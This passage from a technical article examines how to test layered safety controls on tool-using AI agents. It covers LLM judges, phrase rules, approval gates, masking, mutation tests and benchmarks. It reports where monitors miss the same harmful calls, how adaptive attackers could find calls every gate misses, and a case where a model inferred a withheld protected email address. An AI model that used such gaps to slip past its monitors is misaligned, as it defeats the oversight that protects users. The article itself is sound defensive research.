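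Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen even if the teams never influence each other. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs written independently then both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)², and the average over all inputs is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the joint failure rate found by multiplying the two gates' individual failure rates. The variance of θ adds to this rate unless every input is equally hard, in which case the variance is zero.

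The same reasoning applies to judges. Suppose 10% of bad calls are hard, and each judge misses 70% of the hard ones and 4% of the easy ones. Suppose also that the judges' errors on any particular call are independent.

| | Hard calls | Easy calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad calls | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| One judge misses | 70% | 4% | 10.6% |
| Both judges miss | 49% | 0.16% | 5.0% |

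Multiplying 10.6% by itself gives 1.1%. These invented numbers are very close to the real ones for Haiku and Opus, so shared difficulty could in principle explain the whole overlap, even if the models have no common flaw in how they judge.

It is unclear whether the judges miss the same actions because they share a flaw or because those actions are hard to judge. Yang graded each action's difficulty by how many of the other gates got it wrong, then estimated that difficulty explained 31.8% to 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which gates were used for grading and how reviews were counted. The remainder doesn't prove a shared flaw, because the grading is crude and probably misses some of the difficulty.

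Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams write by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance becomes a covariance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the calls that are hard for a judge are no harder than others for a phrase rule, the covariance is zero, and multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of calls that both miss. In the example, if a rule layer missed 13.4% of hard and easy calls alike, the rule layer and one judge would both miss 1.4% of calls. If the rules did best on the calls that are hard for the judge, the covariance would be negative, and the pair would miss fewer calls than if their misses were independent. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for redundant systems in general, including hardware, in *The impact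 of diversity upon common mode failures*.

This helps explain the difference between Yang's two kinds of pair. A pattern matches a dangerous command however reasonable the action sounds, while a judge can recognise harm that no pattern describes. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that if one method's versions are unreliable enough, a system that mixes two methods can fail more often than one that uses the better method twice. The rules' results on the cloud set come close to that situation. Littlewood and colleagues also conclude that engineers have to measure whether two versions are independent and can't assume it because they were built separately.

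### How independent are the rules and the judges?

Yang's test detected no link between the rules' failures and the judges', but it did not establish that they fail independently. Before the final data collection, Yang set a standard for independence based on the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a judge missing an action that the rules missed with the odds of it missing one that they caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and the standard required the 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. No pair met it. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so GPT-5.5 could be much less likely or much more likely to miss an action that the rules missed.

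Pooling the three sets also makes the rules and Opus look more independent than they are on similar calls. Of the 75 bad actions the rules missed, 46 were in the cloud set, and Opus caught all but one of those. In the general set, Opus missed six of the 21 bad actions the rules missed (29%), compared with at most 17% of all the bad actions in that set. With only six cases, the difference could be chance. But on the general set alone, the rules with one judge came to only 1.66 to 1.82 layers by the strict count. Part of the pair's strength therefore comes from the two gates being weak in different areas. This benefit is real, but its size depends on the mix of calls an agent makes.

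The three sets also favour the rules because they come from the project in which Yang developed the rule layer. The developers used one set to tune the rules, and when an action in the general set exposed a missing rule, they added it. The most useful check is therefore a run on 558 risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark, RedCode-Exec. Every gate missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules with one judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, down from between 0.86 and 1.10 on Yang's own sets. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules and a judge still overlapped less than two judges did, but they were no longer close to independent.

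The ranking also held when the models changed. For one batch of tests, Yang fixed the exact version of each Claude judge. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 bad actions in that batch, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5 in the main test. The rules plus one judge still counted as about two layers, and pairs of judges as well under two. The overlap between gates therefore seems more stable than the number of calls each one misses.

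None of these figures covers an attacker who adapts. People or language models wrote the actions in advance, and nobody revised them after seeing which ones got through. An attacker who could try again would look for calls that every gate misses, and two independent gates offer no particular protection against someone who finds one. For an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, a company can reasonably use the results to choose between a second judge and a set of rules, but the results are much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks.

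### Protections added one at a time

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured additions differently, by building up a system layer by layer. They work at the software company Redpanda Data and tested a simplified version of its product, which sits between the agent and its tools, outside the model's control. Like an ordinary gate, the product can refuse or hold a call. It can also narrow a search before it runs and remove data from the result before the model sees it.

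The test had 71 office tasks on simulated copies of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles workplace requests. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had six written rules about handling data. A run counted as protected if no protected data reached the model, no exact protected value appeared in its answer and no forbidden change went through. With the written rules alone, 38.1% of runs were protected. Millstone and colleagues then added the layers in one fixed order:

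| Layers in place | Runs protected | Requested job done |
|---|---|---|
| Record controls (refuse calls, narrow searches, filter records) | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Plus removal of whole fields, such as private notes | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Plus masking of field values and a guard on changes | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| Plus masking of patterns, such as passwords, in free text | 100% | 66.2% |

Every step raised protection, but the share of jobs done fell by about nine points from the first step to the last because the stricter layers blocked more of the requested work. The 100% figure applies only to these tasks and this agent. In the wider experiment with four models, Millstone and colleagues found a protected email address in four answers from 1,065 runs with all layers on. The model had never received the address but had worked it out from other information.

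How much each step adds depends on how the tasks are weighted. In the table, field removal adds 22.7 points and pattern masking adds 11.4. However, many of the tasks are variants of the same scenario, with 12 in the largest group. When Millstone and colleagues gave each of the 35 scenarios equal weight, field removal added 9.9 points, the joint step of value masking and the guard added 7.8, and pattern masking added 11.5. This moves pattern masking from the smallest step to the largest, although the margins of error are wide enough that any of the three could be the largest. Because value masking and the guard were added together, their separate gains can't be determined from this step.

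A layer adds little if it acts too late. In another comparison, Millstone and colleagues gave the same agent, instead of the product, a second model that reviewed its messages to the user. This setup protected only 41.4% of runs, barely more than with the written rules alone. By the time a message reached the reviewer, the agent had already received the data and made any forbidden change.

As with the office agent's two controls, the order of a ladder matters, because each layer gets credit only for what the earlier ones left over. Yang's counts make this easy to see, since they allow the same gates to be stacked in two orders. By the strict count, the bad actions still missed are:

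| Rules last | Missed | Rules second | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 61 | Opus | 61 |
| Plus Haiku | 35 | Plus the rules | 7 |
| Plus Sonnet | 32 | Plus the other three judges | 2 |
| Plus GPT-5.5 | 19 | | |
| Plus the rules | 2 | | |

The rules catch 17 additional actions if they are added last and 54 if they are added second. In both orders, the finished stack has the same gates and misses the same two actions.

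The ladder of Millstone and colleagues can favour the earlier layers in the same way. If a private note contains a password, either field removal or pattern masking would keep it from the model, but field removal gets the credit because it was added first. Their measure can also favour the later layer, because a run counts as protected only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a task exposes a private note and, in a separate comment, a password. Field removal alone stops the first leak but the run still fails, so pattern masking, added next, gets all the credit for a success that needed both. Because only one order was tested, we can't tell how much each effect contributed. The last step shows what pattern masking adds for a company that already has the other layers, but not what that company would lose by removing one of them.

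## How can each control be tested separately?

Millstone and colleagues could measure what each layer added to the earlier ones, but not what it does on its own. A company can measure both if its test includes calls that only one control should stop. For the office agent, such a test has six steps:

1. List each control with the calls that it alone should stop.
2. Write at least one test call for each control that no other rule matches.
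3. Send the calls straight to the gate and log every rule that fires.
4. Repeat this with every combination of controls switched on and off.
5. Break each control on purpose and check that a test result changes.
6. Send legitimate requests and check that they still go through.

The test needs copies of the payment service, the mailbox and the files, because some of these runs let bad calls through.

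### Calls that only one control should stop

Only the approval requirement should stop a bad payment with the memo "Invoice 2291", and only the phrase rule should stop an email that tells the bank to make a wire transfer. The test with 100 bad calls included ten such emails but no such payment, so it couldn't show whether the approval requirement worked.

Engineers of safety-critical software have a formal standard for this, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The aviation guideline DO-178C calls for it in software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. In its strictest form, MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition in a decision, in which changing that condition alone changes the result. The office agent's gate makes this decision:

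stop = (the tool is `send_payment`) or (the text contains a listed phrase)

Three calls are enough to test it.

| Call | Tool is `send_payment` | Listed phrase | Gate should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, "Invoice 2291" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email ordering a wire transfer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email confirming a meeting | No | No | No |

The invoice payment and the meeting email differ only in the first condition, so they test the approval requirement. The two emails differ only in the second condition, so they test the phrase rule. Testing a gate with *n* such conditions joined by "or" requires *n* + 1 calls, so 45 one-condition rules would require 46.

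MC/DC tests how the conditions combine, but not whether each condition is right. For example, the wire-transfer email shows that the phrase rule matches the phrase in that email, but not whether other phrases are missing from its list.

Some rules apply only to calls that another control already covers. For example, a rule may refuse payments above $10,000 when every payment already needs approval. The company can test that rule separately only by switching off the approval requirement in the test copy or by checking the rule's own result in the log.

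The tester should send test calls directly to the control, because a cautious model may never propose them. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) includes attacks that reach its gate without passing through a model, so the model's refusals aren't counted as blocks by the gate. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend checking which unauthorised actions remain possible, as well as what the agent did.

### Which check stopped the call?

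A gate can block a test call for a reason other than the one being tested. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, guard against this by specifying both the expected decision and the expected reason in advance. Their gate checks the subgoals an agent sets for itself and the actions that follow from them. It returned the expected decision and reason in all 129 artificial cases they wrote, which vary one quantity at a time, such as the number of goals or the length of a plan.

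Two of these cases would have been misleading without the reason for the denial. In one, the agent submits 29 statements about which step must come before which, one more than the gate accepts. The statements also form a loop, which makes them impossible to satisfy. The gate rejects the list for its length without checking for the loop, so the rejection doesn't show that the loop check works. In the other, the number of combinations to check is exactly at the limit of 4,096, and the gate denies the request because the proposal is incomplete, not because of the limit.

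Zhu and Wang also tested their audit program, which checks the gate's records for tampering. Each record carries a fingerprint of its contents, so the program can reject a crude alteration just because the fingerprint no longer matches. To rule out that reason, they recalculated the fingerprints of 1,631 of the 2,692 altered records. The program still rejected every one, so it must have found a fault in the contents.

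Tong and colleagues' gate ties an approval to at most one outside effect, such as a single email. They report 13 cases, each changing one factor in an otherwise valid process, and identify the check responsible for the result in each. In 11 cases, a check rejected the request before it had any effect. The other two altered the evidence after a legitimate action had run, so they tested the audit rather than the gate.

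For each case, Tong and colleagues show which stages the request passed, which check rejected it and which stages it never reached. A request with the wrong credential passed several stages before the gate refused it, and the refusal left one unit of the user's quota reserved until a recovery step could release it. A test that checked only whether the email was sent would have missed the reserved quota.

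Tong and colleagues acknowledge that knowing which check stopped a call doesn't show that the check is necessary. A later check might have stopped it too. To find out, a tester has to switch off the check that blocked the call and run the case again.

### All combinations of controls

Two controls have four combinations. If a refusal outranks a hold, the office agent's gate should produce these results:

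| Call | Both on | Only approval on | Only phrase rule on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, "Invoice 2291" | Held | Held | Runs | Runs |
| Email ordering a wire transfer | Refused | Runs | Refused | Runs |
| Payment, "wire transfer, March" | Refused | Held | Refused | Runs |
| Email confirming a meeting | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The third row shows the masking, because the payment is stopped unless both controls are off. The first two rows show the loss of either control immediately. The last column also shows whether anything else is stopping the bad calls. If one still fails with both controls off, the failure must have another cause, such as a third control or a tool that doesn't exist.

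The number of combinations doubles with each control, so ten controls have 1,024. But testing them all is often unnecessary. If controls can only stop calls, and each works the same way whatever the others do, a set of controls *C* stops exactly the calls that at least one of them stops:

calls stopped by *C* = union of Sᵢ over the controls *i* in *C*

Here Sᵢ is the set of test calls that control *i* stops when it is the only one switched on. Ten runs, each with a single control on, are then enough to work out all 1,024 results.

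Testing controls one at a time doesn't work if one control can change what another does. For example, an *allow* rule in Azure SRE Agent can cancel an approval requirement. It also doesn't work with a live agent that tries something else after a refusal. If three of ten controls affect one another, the company can test all eight combinations of those three, then test the other seven one at a time, for a total of 15 runs.

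An approval requirement needs extra test cases to check what happens once the call is held. The payment should run once if the manager approves it, and not at all if she rejects it or hasn't answered. If the payee changes after she approves, the gate should require a new approval. A program can supply the manager's answers, since these cases test the mechanism rather than her judgement.

### Breaking a control on purpose

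Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. The tester makes a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If no result changes, the tests can't detect that fault. Mutants of the office agent's gate could include:

- an approval requirement that is switched off;
- an approval requirement with the tool's name misspelled;
- a phrase list without "wire transfer";
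- a harness that sends a held payment before the manager answers.

The test with 100 bad calls would miss the first two, but the payment marked "Invoice 2291" reveals both. A mutant can also survive because the broken rule is redundant, so someone has to check each survivor. Zhu and Wang applied the method to a formal model of their gate. They made 13 versions with one defect each and found a case that exposed every defect.

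The most detailed results come from a program that checks policies before anyone uses them; it does not check an agent's calls. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn written access policies into a graph of permissions, then checked the graph for errors with five kinds of test. To evaluate these tests, they made 918 graphs with one added fault each. The first run detected 855 of the faults (93.1%).

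Sixty of the 63 misses were permissions with no basis in the written policy, so Habib and colleagues added a check that every permission cites the sentence it came from. On the same graphs, the program detected none of these faults with the check off and all of them with it on. This is strong evidence for the check, because nothing else changed between the two runs.

In the last three misses, an existing error hid the new fault. Each new fault was added to a permission that the program had already flagged as wrong. Habib and colleagues count a fault as detected if it worsens one of the program's scores, and the scores already reflected the old error. After they corrected the old error, the program detected the new faults. In a larger trial, it detected all 2,323 faults added to correct permissions.

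The same thing could happen to the office agent. If a typo already stops the phrase rule from recognising "wire transfer", the test email gets through whether the rule is on or off. The tester should therefore fix every failing case before adding deliberate faults.

Deliberate faults can also be too easy to detect if they are designed around a program's own checks. Habib and colleagues had designed their eight kinds of fault this way, so they added four kinds based on mistakes their language models had made. The program detected between 96.7% and 99.2% of three kinds but only 9.2% (11 of 120) of the fourth, in which a permission for one item in a record becomes a permission for the whole record. The graph still looks valid, although users can see more than they should. The 93.1% and even the later 99.7% are therefore weak evidence of how well the program detects mistakes of this kind. A company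 testing a gate should base some of its mutants on faults it has actually had.

### Legitimate requests

A gate that refused every call would pass all the tests so far except the meeting email. Each bad call should therefore have a legitimate counterpart that differs only in what makes the call bad. The counterpart of the email ordering a wire transfer is a reply to a customer's question about wire transfers. The phrase rule wrongly blocks this reply.

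Zhu and Wang built 48 such pairs. Their gate stopped every bad version and completed every legitimate one. A simpler checker, which looked at the whole plan and its history, stopped 37 of the bad versions. The other 11 needed checks on resources, outdated permissions or how subgoals combine. Only one of the 11 tested the check on combined subgoals, so there is much less evidence for that check than for the gate as a whole.

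The test should also include complete tasks. Tong and colleagues' gate blocked 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matched legitimate requests. But in its strictest setting, which accepts only the exact actions a user approved in advance, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. This is presumably because agents often turn out, partway through a task, to need an action that wasn't on the approved list.

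### Controls that rarely fire

Testers often measure a control by removing it and comparing success rates. This works badly for a control that seldom acts. Because a gate can change only the runs in which it fires, the change in the success rate has an upper limit:

|Δ| ≤ f

where Δ is the true change and *f* is the share of runs in which the gate fires. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use this limit in a study of agents on medical tasks. One feature of the harnesses they compared summarises old parts of the conversation when the model's memory fills up. It acted in only 2% to 5% of runs, so it could explain at most that much of the difference between harnesses.

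The passenger-count gate of Reddy and colleagues refused nine calls in 250 runs, so it fired in at most 3.6% of them. Suppose every refusal decided the outcome of a run, which is very generous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two success rates near *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many runs per condition:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

With *p* = 0.42 and *d* = 0.036, this comes to roughly 2,900 runs with the gate and 2,900 without it. Checking whether the gate works would take only a few test calls with the wrong number of passengers.

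Wang and colleagues tested summaries in a simple harness, where they gave the model less room for its history so that it would have to be summarized. Without summaries, one model ran out of room in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. On short calculation tasks, removing summaries made almost no difference. A tester who used only the calculation tasks might have removed a feature that the browser tasks needed.

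A forced test shows what a control does when it fires, but not how much it matters in normal use. To judge that, the company also needs to know how often the control fires on the company's own traffic. This limit doesn't apply to controls that influence the agent before they fire. For example, the agent could see Voroshilov's statement of the authorised task on every turn.

### Fifty trials without a miss

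If a control stops 50 bad calls out of 50, its true miss rate may still be almost 6%. With a miss rate *p*, the chance of 50 catches in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

For larger numbers of trials, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Bad calls tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
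|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Tong and colleagues' 44 blocked attacks are consistent with a miss rate of up to 6.6% on similar attacks. In 50 trials, the upper limit would be 5.8% with no misses and 9.1% with one.

Each control's miss rate has to be estimated from only the calls that test that control. If 50 calls are divided equally among five controls, each control gets ten, and its miss rate could be as high as 26%.

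The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the calls the agent will make. Sending the same email to a phrase rule 50 times counts as one trial, because the rule always gives the same answer. For a rule that reads only the tool's name, a few cases are probably enough, since it treats every payment the same way. A phrase rule needs many different wordings, and an LLM judge also needs repeated runs, because its verdict on the same call can change. The finance manager needs the largest test if the company wants to know how many bad payments she refuses.

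### Benchmarks for an approval requirement

A company might hope to use a public benchmark instead of writing its own cases. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined whether existing benchmarks can test rules that depend on earlier events. They ran their rules over recorded agent runs, without running an agent. The basic approval rule is:

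for every risky action, an approval must come earlier in the record

A rule that requires approval before risky actions can't work properly on AgentDojo. In each of the 6,899 recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. Nobody can approve a proposed action, and none of the 68 tools is designed for approval. The rule therefore flags every risky action, just as a ban on risky actions would. In the banking tasks, their rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. A more precise rule, which ties each approval to a particular payment, had nothing to check in any of 1,545 banking runs.

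They then looked for approvals in τ-bench and in STAC, a collection of recorded attacks in which harmless-looking steps lead to a harmful one.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Runs with permission before the harmful step or change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |
| Includes attacks | Yes | Yes, only attacks | No |

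In 1,039 τ-bench runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes a record. Each permission answers a message in which the agent had called no tool, so the user was responding to a proposal. These runs are about 59% of those that include a change, which make up 88.7% of all runs. Kekatos and colleagues found the permissions by searching for typical wording, so they may have missed some, and the user may not have approved everything the agent did next.

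τ-bench is therefore suitable for testing whether an agent asks first and whether a gate recognises the answer. Because it labels no attacks, it can't show whether approval stops them. Its approver is also a simulated customer who agrees to their own request, which is quite different from a finance manager judging somebody else's payment. Kekatos and colleagues recommend a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. To test the office agent, such a benchmark would also need an approver who sometimes makes mistakes.

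Adding approvals to a benchmark still wouldn't separate every good rule from a bad one, because some rules perform differently only when the record contains false entries. Kekatos and colleagues compared two checks on whether a payee was already known. One accepted any entry in the record that looked like account data, while the other accepted only answers to look-ups the agent had made. On unaltered runs, both flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs. When the researchers added false entries to the record, the first check no longer flagged 94% of the runs it had flagged before, while the second still flagged all of its runs.

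### What the log should contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. The harness already has this information when it calls a tool, so they expect recording it to add little overhead.

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and when | Time, actor, session |
| What the call did | Tool, action, object, recipient |
| What it relied on | Source of the information, how far that source is trusted, approval number |
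| What changed | State before, state after |

For the office agent, the approval number would link each payment to the manager's decision, and the state before the call would show whether somebody had already paid the invoice. The AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge collections all lack real timestamps and structured records of the state before and after each call. A benchmark must also give somebody the opportunity to approve calls, or the approval field will stay empty, as it would in AgentDojo.

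The twelve fields describe the agent's actions but not the gate's decisions, so they would not reveal masking. To detect it, the log also needs an entry for each rule, recording whether the rule matched, did not match or never ran, along with its verdict and reason. A gate that stops at the first refusal would have to evaluate the remaining rules for the log, even though they can't change the outcome.

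With such a log, the company can see that the approval requirement is broken even while the phrase rule still refuses the payment. But somebody has to notice that the log entry changed, so the company should run the test calls after every update and have the software compare each rule's entry with the expected one.
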